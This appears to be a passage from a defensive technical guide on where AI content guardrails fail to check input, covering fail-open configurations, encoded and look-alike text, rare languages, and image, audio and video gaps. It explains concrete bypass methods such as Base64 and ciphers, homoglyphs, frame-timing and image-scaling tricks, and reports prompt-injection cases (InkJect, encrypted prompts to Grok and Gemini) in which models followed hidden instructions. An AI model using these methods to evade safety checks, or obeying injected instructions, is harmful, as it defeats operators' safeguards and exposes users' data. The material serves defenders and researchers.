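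In the cases so far, Model Armor has returned a result, but the check can also be skipped entirely. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* says that Google's platform for running its Gemini models skips the check and continues processing the request if Model Armor is not available in the region, is temporarily unreachable, or has an internal error. Google warns that this can "occasionally expose unscreened prompts or responses".

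Some setup mistakes make requests fail instead of letting them through unchecked. A request fails if the platform sends it to a region where the operator's Model Armor template (the saved set of filters and thresholds) doesn't exist. In blocking mode, the platform also reports permission and quota problems as errors. So a missing template stops the bookshop's service, while an outage at Model Armor leaves it running without the guardrail.

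Google says the behaviour during connection failures is meant to keep the service available. That is a reasonable priority for many applications, but operators need to know when it happens, and Promptfoo points out that a successful answer without a block signal does not prove that Model Armor screened anything. Answers delivered through the platform also lack the detailed result for each filter. Promptfoo advises operators to turn on Google's logging service and count skipped or failed checks separately from clean ones.

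### Results that a gateway ignores

A gateway can lose a result that a guardrail has reported correctly. Kong sells a gateway with a plugin that sends chat messages to Google's Model Armor and acts on the response. According to Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor*, the plugin used to silently ignore results from any filter type it didn't recognise. If Google had introduced a new filter and that filter had found a match, the plugin would have ignored the match and the gateway would have allowed a message it should have blocked.

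Since version 3.14, the plugin has blocked requests when it receives an unrecognised type of result. Kong released that version on 7 April 2026 and added the same change to the older 3.13 series a day later. This applies default deny to the guardrail's results. The gateway may therefore block harmless requests if an operator adds a new Google filter before Kong supports it. Kong recommends using only filter types that the plugin supports.

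Kong's plugin had earlier mishandled a filter that was already in use. Model Armor's filters for harmful content and prompt injection report a match with a confidence level, but its sensitive-data filter returns a list of findings, each with a type and a likelihood. The plugin, first released in October 2025, did not handle that format, so it failed to detect sensitive-data violations until it was fixed in December. An operator using the filter to catch credit card numbers would have seen no blocks, whether or not customers had sent any.

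Blocking unknown results doesn't help with text that never reaches Model Armor. In August 2026 Kong fixed a separate fault in which its guardrail plugins failed to extract prompts from OpenAI-format requests that used the `input_text` content type. With no text to submit, the plugin could not get a meaningful result.

Kong's documentation does not explain what the plugin does when Google reports a known filter as skipped. TrueFoundry's *Google Model Armor* says that its gateway blocks content when the overall state is `MATCH_FOUND`, but it also gives no rule for skipped filters. Bifrost's *Google Model Armor* says that its gateway lets content through unchanged if Model Armor returns no match. Any of these products might still check for skips in its code. An operator could find out by sending a harmless message that exceeds the token limit and seeing whether the gateway treats it as clean.

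### Voice messages that Stream skips

Stream, a company that sells chat software, moderates voice messages by transcribing each recording and classifying the transcript. Stream's *Audio Moderation* lists the MIME types the service accepts, which are labels such as `audio/mpeg` that identify a file's format. If an upload's label is not on the list, Stream skips it "without moderating". The list does not include `audio/ogg`, a common label for voice notes. Stream also skips files larger than 25 MB.

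Stream calls its list an allowlist, but it lets unlisted file types through unchecked, whereas a default-deny gateway would block them. Operators who want to keep such files out have to restrict uploads separately, using a setting in Stream's chat product or, if they use only the moderation service, their own file-type filter.

Stream does fail closed on the number of files, rejecting any request with more than ten audio attachments before transcribing anything. Eleven short voice notes in one request would get an error, while a single 30 MB recording would go through unchecked.

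Audio moderation is also off until the operator sets at least one rule with an action in the audio configuration. Existing text rules do not apply to audio, so if the bookshop had a rule against hate speech in typed messages, it would need to add another for recordings.

Even when everything is set up correctly, Stream accepts the recording immediately and then takes from a few seconds to several minutes to check it in the background. Until the check finishes, the status is "pending", which software with only a true-or-false field might store as "not flagged". If the bookshop forwarded each voice note to its model on arrival, the model could answer the customer before Stream had finished the transcript.

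## Encoded, disguised and rare-language text

A text classifier can receive every character of a message and still miss its meaning. Suppose the bookshop's guardrail simply blocks the word "hello". A customer can get past it by typing "aGVsbG8=", which is "hello" in Base64 and shares no characters with the original. The model behind the filter can decode the string and return the greeting.

The filter ran and found no match, so the log shows an ordinary "allowed". There are many ways to get the same result:

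| Disguise | What "hello" becomes |
|---|---|
| Base64 | aGVsbG8= |
| Hexadecimal | 68656c6c6f |
| URL encoding | %68%65%6c%6c%6f |
| ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places | uryyb |
| A look-alike letter | hеllo (the "e" is Cyrillic) |
| An invisible character | hello (with an unseen character after the "h") |
| Another language | sawubona (Zulu) |

*Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), which classifies jailbreaks by technique, groups encodings, look-alike scripts and rare languages together because they all make a request less like the text that developers use in safety training.

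A trained classifier is more flexible than a word list but has a similar weakness. Software splits each message into fragments called tokens, and the classifier has learned from its training data which combinations tend to be harmful. The fragments of "aGVsbG8=" probably appeared rarely in that data, if at all, and had no particular connection with greetings. The classifier still returns a score, because it has no output for "unrecognised".

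### Encodings and ciphers

Base64 takes three bytes at a time and splits their 24 bits into four groups of six, each of which selects one of 64 characters. A word's encoding therefore depends on where the word falls in the message. For example, "say hello" becomes "c2F5IGhlbGxv", which doesn't contain "aGVsbG8=", the encoding of "hello" alone. If the bookshop added "aGVsbG8=" to its filter, the filter would catch little more than a "hello" sent on its own.

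According to Google Cloud, Model Armor doesn't decode or inspect text in Base64, hexadecimal, URL encoding or ciphertext. A Base64 message is still valid text, so the filters can presumably run on it and report no match. In that case, even a gateway that checks for skipped filters would treat the message as clean.

In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) tested how Base64 encoding affects a small classifier that scores each prompt's harm from 0 to 1 and blocks it at 0.25 or above. The classifier caught 7 of 100 harmful prompts in Base64, with an average score of 0.09. With a decoding step first, it caught all 100, and the average rose to 0.63. The harmless prompts in the test were plain text, so the experiment doesn't show how often the classifier would block a harmless Base64 message.

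### Why the model can read what the guardrail cannot

Disguised text can do harm only if the model can recover the meaning and the check cannot. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) called their explanation for this "mismatched generalization". A model's general training covers much more text, and more varied text, than its safety training, so the model can learn to follow instructions in Base64 without learning to refuse harmful ones.

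Wei and his co-authors gave the example of a question about what tools would cut down a stop sign. Claude v1.3, then one of the best models available, refused the question when it was asked in plain English but answered it when it was encoded in Base64. The paper was mainly about a model's own refusals, but its argument applies at least as well to a separate classifier, which is usually smaller than the model and has seen less text. The researchers concluded that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. They also warned that larger models could make the mismatch worse unless safety training expanded too.

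Like the obscure cipher in the bookshop example, Base64 is harmless if the model can't read it. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested four open models that are small by current standards, with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). None could read Base64, which Claude v1.3 could already read in 2023.

Some checks look for signs of harm in the model's own internal activity instead of using a separate classifier. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) tested such checks on five ciphers. The checks scored about 60% on a measure where guessing gives 50%, because the underlying model, Llama 3.1, couldn't interpret the ciphers. Such misses matter less because the model can't follow the encoded instructions.

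### Text that becomes readable after the check

Models usually can't read encrypted content either. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation* (2026) tested whether models could find traces of an attack in disguised program code. Most did well when the code was in Base64, but when the researchers encrypted it, detection fell to essentially zero for every model.

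A model that can run code may be able to decrypt text that it couldn't read unaided. In August 2026, researchers at the security company Adversa AI disclosed an attack of this kind on xAI's Grok and Google's Gemini. According to SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini*, the instructions were encrypted, so the guardrails found nothing harmful in them. The model then decrypted the instructions with its own code-running tool. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) explains that guardrails typically scan input as static text, without decrypting it or running code.

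In the Grok attack, the encrypted text was on a web page, and a user who asked Grok to summarise the page could lose private data. In the Gemini attack, the user sent the text directly and got the answer back encrypted, so the output check couldn't read it either.

Adversa reported the Grok attack to xAI on 3 June but got no response, and the attack still worked when the researchers wrote their report. They couldn't report the other attack to Google because its disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks, but the attack's success rate against Gemini had fallen by August. The researchers didn't know whether Google had changed its filters, the model or both.

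To stop either attack, the operator would need another check after decryption. A better input classifier would not have helped, because the instruction was not yet readable when the check ran. The coverage gap therefore depends on the model's tools as well as its reading ability, and an operator can widen it just by turning on code execution.

Cisco Talos' *keep going bro youve got this*, an analysis of material that attackers left behind, found that most of them could persuade models to comply without sophisticated techniques or encoding. Attackers who leave material behind may be less careful than others, so the finding doesn't rule out more skilled use of encodings. But it suggests that a guardrail's failures on plain text are at least as urgent as its failures on encoded text.

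### Look-alike and invisible characters

Some disguises leave the message legible to a person. Unicode, the standard that assigns every character a number, gives the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" different numbers, although they look the same. *Data interference* (2025), a paper on errors in text collections, notes that such look-alikes, or homoglyphs, are widespread on social media and can disrupt hate-speech detection.

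Swapping a letter can change how software splits a word into tokens. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026) cites a finding that altering 10% of the characters in a text changed the split 70% of the time. A common word can become several rare fragments that the classifier may have learned nothing useful about.

*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) measured how replacing characters affects a classifier that detects AI-written text. The classifier reads tokens in a similar way to a safety guardrail, though it isn't one. When 5% of characters were replaced, about 14 per text, 13% of the samples escaped detection. Replacing 20% reduced the detection rate from 100% to 59%, and replacing more made little further difference.

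Invisible characters can split a word without changing how it looks. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 Unicode control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file. The researchers kept 130 that had no visible effect, but they caution that some might show up in other software. A moderator reading a message on screen may therefore not see every character the classifier received.

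A disguise can also cause false alarms. Zhang, Xu and their co-authors sent their four models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, in plain text and then with look-alike letters. These are the percentages that each model refused:

| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, look-alike | Harmless, look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92 | 10 | 99 | 99 |
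| Qwen2.5 7B | 92 | 11 | 91 | 30 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95 | 16 | 93 | 48 |
| Mistral 7B | 38 | 1 | 91 | 63 |

Llama refused 99% of the harmless requests written in look-alike characters, so it was no longer distinguishing them from harmful ones. This doesn't show up in the results for harmful requests alone, where all four models look safe. Part of the problem came from the wording around the request, which said the text was encoded and asked the model to work with it. The researchers tested the same wording with undisguised requests and found that it explained most of the models' difficulty in telling harmful from harmless requests in two cases, while the look-alike characters mattered more for a third model.

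The models themselves made these refusals, but a separate classifier could presumably make the same mistake. The bookshop might be happy to block all look-alike text, since few customers need it. A social network whose users like decorative lettering would probably get complaints if it did the same.

### Languages the classifier has seldom seen

When a customer writes to the bookshop in Yoruba, the effect on the classifier can be similar to that of disguised text, even though the customer isn't disguising anything. Researchers call a language "low-resource" when developers have much less text to train on in it than in other languages.

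Microsoft trained and tested its text classifiers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm on eight languages: English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. It says the service can work in many others, but detection accuracy and false alarms may vary, and it advises customers to run their own tests. Operators of Google's Model Armor have to enable multi-language detection, so those who rely on default settings may have less coverage than the product allows.

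The best-known evidence that a prompt's language affects whether safeguards stop it is a 2023 study by Yong, Menghini and Bach, recounted in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). They translated harmful English prompts into low-resource languages and sent them to a widely used model. The share that got past its safeguards rose from under 1% to 79%. Developers have since built guard models for many more languages, including PolyGuard, which covers 17, and Qwen3Guard, which covers 119.

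These totals don't show how well a guard works in each language. Much of the training data is machine-translated English safety data, which could easily miss insults and threats that only make sense locally. Some guards also cover languages for which they had no safety examples. *CREST* (2025) describes a guard for 100 languages that its developers trained on only 13. They grouped similar languages and chose one or two well-documented ones from each group, expecting the guard to apply what it learned to the rest.

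*SingGuard* (2026), which introduces a guard model of the same name, compares several guards on two multilingual test sets. PolyGuardPrompts contains the same prompts in many languages, while RTP-LX contains toxic prompts that people actually wrote in different languages. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct (precision) with the share of harmful prompts that the guard catches (recall):

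F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Guard model | PolyGuardPrompts | RTP-LX |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B, in its looser setting | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| WildGuard | 0.77 | 0.55 |

A guard whose flags were 95% correct but which caught only 36% of harmful prompts would score about 0.52. *SingGuard* reports this kind of imbalance in several models, which flag too few harmful prompts in languages other than English. SingGuard-8B scored 0.89 on RTP-LX, so a guard can do much better. But both sets are multilingual, and RTP-LX also contains subtle insults that are hard to judge in any language, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of language.

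A guard that recognises nothing in a language will produce no false alarms in it. To avoid rewarding this, *BabelSafe* (2026), a benchmark that compares 11 multilingual guards, highlights false-alarm rates only for guards that catch at least half of the unsafe content.

English results can be especially misleading. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) tested guards on African languages and found that every model family did best on the English baseline, where one Qwen model scored 98.56 out of 100 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard scored 97.26. The paper calls such scores a "deceptive ceiling" because they don't carry over to low-resource languages.

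Rare languages aren't always the weak point, however. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analysed 1.9 million responses from 61 model configurations in 10 languages. For 22 configurations, attacks succeeded more often in English than in low-resource languages. This may be because some models understand a rare language too poorly to give a harmful answer in it. If so, the difference might disappear as they get better at the language. The study tested the models' own safety behaviour, so it doesn't show that separate classifiers work as well in rare languages as in English.

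### Can training on more disguises be enough?

Adding encoded, altered and translated examples to the classifier's training data should help it catch disguises that resemble those examples. It is less clear how much this helps with new disguises.

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared ten guard models on 1,445 prompts, all in English. Of these, 1,300 came from published collections and 145 were new. The percentages that five of the guards classified correctly were:

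| Guard model | Published prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0 | 33.8 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1 | 41.5 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8 | 46.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9 | 51.0 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2 | 49.7 |

The guards that scored highest on published prompts had the largest drops in score on new ones. They may have been trained on some of the published prompts, though Young acknowledges that the comparison can't prove this. The new prompts also differed in using professional pretexts instead of encodings, and it's debatable whether some of them are harmful. In one, a person claiming to work for a vendor asks how to get into the company's vendor database, a question a real vendor might well ask. The results are still a reason to distrust high scores on familiar examples, including familiar disguises.

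*Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, 2026) provides better evidence that training helps. In this attack, the harmful request stays readable, but added text imitates the guard's own prompt, so the guard judges a harmless passage instead of the request. Kanwat trained a guard called Shieldstral on some families of the attack and tested it on others. Before training, 75.0% of the attacks from the unseen families got through. After training, 0.8% got through in one run and 1.6% in another, and the guard's accuracy on ordinary text barely changed.

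So a guard can learn something more general than a list of known tricks. But Kanwat then ran an automated search that had access to the guard's score and could make up to 300 attempts per request, and it got 47 of 50 requests past the trained guard. It usually succeeded by placing the added text where only 162 of 10,000 attacked training examples had it. Access to the score was an unusual advantage, because a bookshop customer would see at most whether the shop had blocked a message.

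Kanwat also tested a detector that used a fixed list of English patterns. It stopped every attack from the families used in training but missed 23.2% of those from unseen families. All the misses came from two families that used Spanish or Chinese labels. A longer list would catch these attacks, but an attacker could then try another language.

Training a model on plain requests doesn't necessarily close the gap between how well it handles plain and disguised ones. Zhang, Xu and their co-authors followed one family of models through a standard series of training stages and measured how much more often each version refused harmful requests than harmless ones. That difference rose from 55 to 80 percentage points for plain text and from 20 to 46 for look-alike text, so the gap between the two stayed at about 35 points. The series wasn't designed specifically to teach models to handle disguised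 text, so targeted training might do better.

A small classifier is also limited in what it can learn. It would have to decode each disguise as well as judge the content, and people can always invent a new cipher and explain its rules in the same message. The theoretical limit on filters that run much faster than the model supports the same conclusion. More training can make attacks rarer and harder to carry out, but it can't give a guardrail complete coverage or help it detect an instruction that is still encrypted when the check runs.

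Disguised text is easier to detect than to read. *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes dividing the number of characters in a message by the number of tokens. Encoded text tends to break into shorter tokens than ordinary text, so its ratio is lower. With a suitable threshold, this method identified Base64 with 99.4 to 99.8% accuracy, depending on the tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens). The system can then refuse the message or decode it and check it again.

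The method doesn't distinguish harmful from harmless encoded text, and a single look-alike letter in a long message would barely change the ratio. Tokenizers also tend to split rare languages into short pieces, so with a threshold chosen on English messages, the method might misclassify the customer's question in Yoruba as encoded text.

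## Images, audio and video

A photo reaches the bookshop's software as a grid of coloured dots, and a voice note as a series of sound-pressure readings. Neither contains text characters, so a text classifier cannot read either. The shop can convert the photo or recording into text for its existing guardrail, or add a classifier that works directly on images or sound.

Translation is usually easier to add, because the shop keeps one policy and one classifier. Optical character recognition (OCR) turns lettering in an image into text, and a captioning model briefly describes the picture. Speech recognition turns a recording into a transcript. Video can be sampled as still frames, with each frame checked as an image. All of these methods discard part of the original. If the shop then forwards the original to the model, the discarded part is in the coverage gap.

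### What text recognition and captions lose

OCR returns words but may lose their arrangement. If a customer scatters the words of the forbidden question across a sheet of paper and joins them with arrows, OCR software that works from left to right would return the words in the wrong order and drop the arrows. A model that can follow arrows would still be able to read the question.

OCR also returns nothing for a message drawn as pictures. NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI* describes how the company's red team (staff who attack systems to find weaknesses) wrote "print hello world" as pictures of a printer, a waving person and a globe. A caption would probably mention all three objects, but a text filter is unlikely to recognise that list as a command. NVIDIA links the problem to models such as Meta's Llama 4, which convert text and images into a shared internal form and so can interpret pictures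 that contain no words.

Some altered images contain no symbols. *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* describes natural-looking pictures that make a model slant its answers in a direction the attacker chose, such as towards a political view. The answers still describe the picture and sound plausible. OCR would find no text, and a caption would probably describe only the visible scene.

Researchers at Florida International University made similar changes to individual pixels. Zimmerman (2026) reports in *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards* that the altered images nearly doubled the number of harmful responses. For example, when given an altered picture of a stoplight, the model explained how to run the light without getting a ticket. The researchers tested BLIP-2, a research model far weaker than current commercial models, so the result may not apply to those.

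Published success rates for such attacks are often 60 to 80%, but Liu and Lao (2026) argue in *VisInject* that these figures combine cases where the image merely disturbs the model's output with cases where the model produces what the attacker wanted. An image that turns an answer into nonsense doesn't give the attacker control, so the usual figures probably overstate the risk of prompt injection.

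### The InkJect disclosure

In July 2026 the AI security company DeepKeep disclosed InkJect, an indirect prompt injection attack that exploits the difference between what OCR can read and what a model can read. The attacker puts an image containing a hidden instruction in a public code repository, and somebody's AI model later fetches the image during ordinary work.

*Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026) describes hiding an instruction in an image by giving the text almost no contrast with its background or by distorting its perspective. Security scanners missed the text, but the models could still read it. In one test, a developer asked a model to add a basic information page to a website. The model also added a login system with administrator credentials, which gave the attacker full access, and the developer saw no sign of it.

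DeepKeep found that GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 were susceptible. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. Antipov (2026), in *Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ*, writes that all four followed the instructions in both forms, although they would have refused the same commands as ordinary text. Davison adds that success rates varied between models, but neither account gives the rates. DeepKeep also has a commercial interest in the problem.

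An operator could raise the contrast of every image and straighten its text before running OCR. That would help against text disguised by low contrast or skewing, but other distortions might need different corrections.

### What a transcript leaves out

A transcript of a voice note records the words but not who spoke them, their tone, or any background sounds. If an adult and a seven-year-old both ask the bookshop for "the most frightening book you have", the transcripts are identical, but the shop would want to answer them differently. *VoxSafeBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that understand speech, includes items like this, where the audio calls for a different response than the transcript alone.

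A recording without words, such as one of a scream or gunfire, may produce an empty transcript, which a text guardrail would presumably not flag.

*From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention* (2026) provides some evidence of how much this matters on a real platform. It compared two systems for moderating video and live streams, using data from more than 100 regions. Both systems received the same contextual information, along with a transcript for one and the sound for the other. The researchers scored both on PR-AUC, which combines precision and recall across all thresholds and has a maximum of 1.

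When the researchers left the audio component untrained for the task, replacing the transcript with sound improved the score by 0.041 for one policy and 0.003 for another. Full training added 0.066 and 0.018. The policy with the larger gains often depended on tone and other non-verbal cues. For the other policy, the transcript evidently kept most of the relevant information. The researchers caution that the comparison can't separate the value of the sound from the effects of transcription errors and extra training.

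### A message between two frames

The bookshop refuses video, but suppose another service accepts it and checks one frame per second. A message that appears on screen for 0.2 seconds is easy for software to miss. If the message appears at a random moment, the chance that a sampled frame contains it is its duration divided by the time between frames:

chance of catching it = 0.2 / 1 = 20%

The check would therefore catch the message about one time in five. An attacker who knew exactly when the service takes its frames could place the message between two of them so that the check never catches it.

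Some systems take a fixed number of frames however long the video is, which makes the intervals much longer:

| Sampling method | Time between frames | Chance of catching a 0.2-second message |
|---|---|---|
| Five frames per second | 0.2 seconds | 100% |
| One frame per second | 1 second | 20% |
| 16 frames from a one-minute video | 3.75 seconds | 5.3% |
| 16 frames from a ten-minute video | 37.5 seconds | 0.5% |

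A message that the guardrail misses matters only if the model receives it, and many models sample frames too. If the model also takes one frame per second, but at moments unrelated to the guardrail's, the chance that the model receives the message and the guardrail misses it is 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%. If both receive the same frames, the chance is zero. If the model takes five frames per second, it always receives the message, and the chance rises to 80%.

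Taking more frames costs more and can increase false alarms. A common rule is to flag the whole video if the classifier flags any frame. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per frame, and treating frames as independent, the rate for a harmless video of n frames is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

This gives about 15% for 16 frames and more than 99% for 600, the number sampled from a ten-minute video at one frame per second. The real rates would be lower, because neighbouring frames look alike and their errors tend to coincide. The operator would probably still have to set a stricter threshold for flagging each frame, and so would catch less.

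Even if a guardrail checks every frame, it can't detect harm that lies in the order of events if it checks each frame separately, as Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *GuardReasoner-Omni*. For example, a video could spell out "How does the new novel end?" one letter at a time, and each frame would show only a harmless letter.

### When the model receives a smaller image

AI systems often shrink a large image before giving it to the model. Suppose software reduces a photo from 4,000 × 4,000 pixels to 1,000 × 1,000 by keeping one pixel from each 4 × 4 block. The small image then depends on only 1 million of the original 16 million pixels, while the other 15 million dominate what a person sees at full size. An attacker can therefore make the two versions show different things. Other methods blend neighbouring pixels, so the attacker has to design the image for the particular method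 used.

Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes images containing an instruction that becomes visible only when the image is shrunk. The security company's researchers used these images to extract user data from systems including Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line tool. They also listed Google Assistant, Vertex AI Studio and Genspark among the vulnerable systems.

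A guardrail that checks the full-size image would miss such an instruction. A guardrail can also miss an instruction if it shrinks the image but the model doesn't. If the guardrail reduces an image to a tenth of its width, lettering 40 pixels high becomes 4 pixels high, which is too small for it to read, but the model can still read the original.

To avoid both problems, the gateway can resize the image once and give the same small copy to the guardrail and the model. That won't work if the model's supplier resizes images again. In that case, the operator could refuse any image large enough for the supplier to shrink.

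### Harmless parts that are harmful together

A customer might send the bookshop a photo of the new novel's cover and type "How does this one end?" The shop has no reason to block a photo of a cover or a question that doesn't name a book, but together they make up the forbidden question.

Two separate classifiers can't detect this, even if each is perfect at its own job. Each would give its part a low harm score, and they would give the same two scores to the cover with "How much is this one?", which the shop is willing to answer. No rule for combining the scores can therefore tell the two messages apart. The check has to consider both parts together, or at least keep more detail about each than a harm score.

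Kang, Fang and Li (2026), in *AudioGuard*, take the second approach for recordings. One component analyses the sound for cues such as a child's voice, a public figure's voice or gunfire. Another transcribes the speech and classifies the text. The guardrail then applies rules such as:

block if (score for public figure's voice ≥ threshold 1) and (score for misinformation ≥ threshold 2)

The rule blocks a recording only if it contains both a public figure's voice and a false claim. A public figure's voice is harmless in most recordings, and an operator may decide to tolerate a false claim from an ordinary speaker. An operator can change these rules without retraining either component, but somebody has to think of each harmful combination in advance.

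Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Defense with SALMONN-Guard*, hid harmful requests in recorded conversations and added a typed question that only referred to something in the recording. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave harmful answers to 58% of the requests when they were typed, 65% when they were spoken and 79% when they were split between the recording and the typed question. Because the recording was harmful by itself, a guardrail that could interpret speech could have caught it without the text, but one that checked only the typed question would have had little chance of catching the attack.

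### What three commercial products check

Documentation for guardrails from Google, Amazon and Microsoft gave this coverage in 2026:

| Product and date | Images | Audio | Video | Text and image in one request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Model Armor, October | JPEG, PNG and BMP, up to 4 MB, one per request | no | no | not supported |
| Amazon Bedrock's image filters, July | PNG and JPEG, up to 4 MB, 20 per request | no | no | accepted |
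| Microsoft's default policies for OpenAI models on Azure, June | yes | yes, except Whisper models | not listed | not specified |

Google Cloud says Model Armor's standard screening methods don't check images that arrive with text, so if a customer types "Can you answer this?" and attaches a photo, the photo isn't screened. The bookshop could send the text and photo in separate requests, but then Model Armor couldn't connect the novel's cover with the question about its ending. Image screening is available only through Google's US and EU multi-region services. Elsewhere, Model Armor returns `FAILURE` for a prompt containing an image, so a gateway can at least detect that the check didn't run.

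Bedrock accepts text and an image in one request, though its documentation doesn't specify whether Bedrock judges them together. Operators have to turn on image filtering themselves. According to AWS's *Block harmful images with content filters*, the filter evaluates only the first 100 words of text in an image. A page of a novel often has about 300 words, so the filter wouldn't evaluate an instruction near the bottom of a photographed page.

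The categories also depend on where the service runs. In four regions, Bedrock can check images for hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks. In the other supported regions, where the feature is still a preview, it does not check images for misconduct or prompt attacks. AWS's sample code also omits these two image checks, although it uses a region that supports all six. A developer who copies the sample will have no image check for prompt injection. OpenAI's moderation endpoint has seven text-only categories, so an image can pass through either service without being checked for every harm on the product's list.

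Microsoft's default policies don't cover Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. Microsoft says Whisper "uses different safety configurations" but doesn't describe them. This may not matter much if an application sends Whisper's transcript to a chat model, because the default policies would then check the text, but it matters more if the application publishes the transcript directly. For other audio models, the defaults cover hate, violence, sexual content, self-harm and jailbreaks. All of these could appear in a transcript, and Microsoft doesn't specify whether the filters also analyse tone or background sound.

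### How well multimodal guard models perform

Several newer guard models accept images, audio or video directly. Zhu and colleagues built one for all four modalities and compared it with others on 24 collections of prompts. They scored each model on F1, here out of 100:

| Model | Text | Images | Video | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 62.8 | 38.8 | 52.7 | – |
| GuardReasoner-VL 7B | 80.0 | 76.1 | 69.0 | – |
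| Qwen3-Omni 30B, a general-purpose model | 76.9 | 47.4 | 45.4 | 83.6 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni 7B | 82.0 | 92.4 | 81.2 | 86.0 |

The image, video and audio columns include some prompts that pair the file with text. Llama Guard 4 and GuardReasoner-VL don't accept video, so the researchers gave them 16 evenly spaced frames from each video and counted it as flagged if the model flagged any frame. GuardReasoner-VL scored 86.3 this way on XD-Violence, a collection of violent and ordinary footage, so a few frames can be enough when the harm stays on screen.

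The new model's score of 92.4 on images is impressive but probably overstates its ability. Four of the five image collections in the test also supplied training data, presumably from separate portions, so the model had learned what those collections count as harmful. This overlap can't explain all of its success, because the model also scored 91.4 on the video part of VA-SafetyBench, which isn't listed as training data.

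Different definitions of harm probably explain some of the low scores. Qwen3-Omni scored 0 on UCF-Crime, a collection of surveillance footage. A clip of a burglary isn't a request for help with one, so a model that screens for harmful requests might reasonably let it through.

F1 also doesn't show the false-alarm rate, which Zhu and colleagues don't report. A guard that flagged everything would score 67 on a test that was half harmful. GuardReasoner-Omni scored 100 on spoken versions of AdvBench's harmful requests, but unless the researchers added harmless ones, a guard that flagged every recording would also score 100. On MuTox, which contains toxic speech in many languages, GuardReasoner-Omni scored only 45.4.

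Yang and colleagues measured both missed harmful recordings and false alarms. They mixed ordinary speech with background sound from violent, sexual or criminal videos, then asked models questions such as whether the recording was suitable for a five-year-old. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model in 2025, wrongly approved 88.6% of these recordings. SALMONN-Guard, which the researchers trained to examine speech, other sounds and text together, missed 5.2%. On 400 harmless recordings, the false-alarm rates were 1% for Gemini and 0% for SALMONN-Guard.

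Even with zero false alarms in 400 recordings, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 0.75%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a service that receives 10,000 harmless voice notes a week would wrongly block about 75 of them. The harmless recordings may also have been easy to classify, because they contained no harmful content of any kind. The paper gives SALMONN-Guard's overall miss rate as about 20% in the abstract but 11.3% in the results table.

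SALMONN-Guard was trained on the same kinds of attack, but it also did well on two kinds that weren't in its training data. It let through none of the 246 attacks that inserted speech and 3% of those that edited speech, so it had learned more than the patterns it was trained on.

Kang and colleagues included harder harmless recordings in their tests, such as sirens in films and sensitive words in lessons. They tested AudioGuard against large general models on their own benchmark. These are the percentages of recordings that each system classified correctly:

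| System | Speech | Sounds without speech | Realistic generated voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 35.7 | 74.9 | 73.2 |
| GPT-Audio | 28.9 | 72.0 | 40.0 |
| AudioGuard | 83.2 | 87.6 | 89.0 |

For a recording with speech, an answer counted as correct only if the system identified both the risk in the voice and the risk in the words. General models often recognised harmful words but failed to identify the voice as, say, a public figure's. A model that made this mistake would still have blocked the recording if the policy forbade those words in any voice, so the low figures for speech don't mean that Gemini 3 let through 64% of the harmful recordings.

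The researchers also dropped any harmful recording that a transcript check had caught. The benchmark is therefore a good test of what sound adds, but it can't show how often transcript checks miss harmful audio in ordinary traffic. The overall accuracy figures include the harmless recordings but don't give a separate false-alarm rate.

### Whether multimodal classifiers close the gap

A multimodal classifier catches nearly all harmful requests sent as plain photos of typed words. In the earlier experiment with undisguised lettering, the guardrail that accepts images blocked almost every harmful request that the text guardrails had missed. An operator who forwards photos to a model but has only a text guardrail would block many more such requests by switching to a multimodal one.

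The classifier may misjudge harder images even when the guardrail checks them. The guardrail examines an InkJect image, for example, but might fail to read the faint text or recognise it as an instruction. The log then shows "allowed" for an image that the guardrail did check. This is still better than never checking the image, because the developer can measure these errors and train the classifier to make fewer of them.

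A guardrail that uses the same vision component as the model should be able to read whatever the model reads, but both may misread the same altered image. Using a different component makes shared mistakes less likely, but the guardrail may then fail to read something that the model can. Developers could use both kinds of guardrail, or add checks that read the model's internal activity, though this would take more time and computing.

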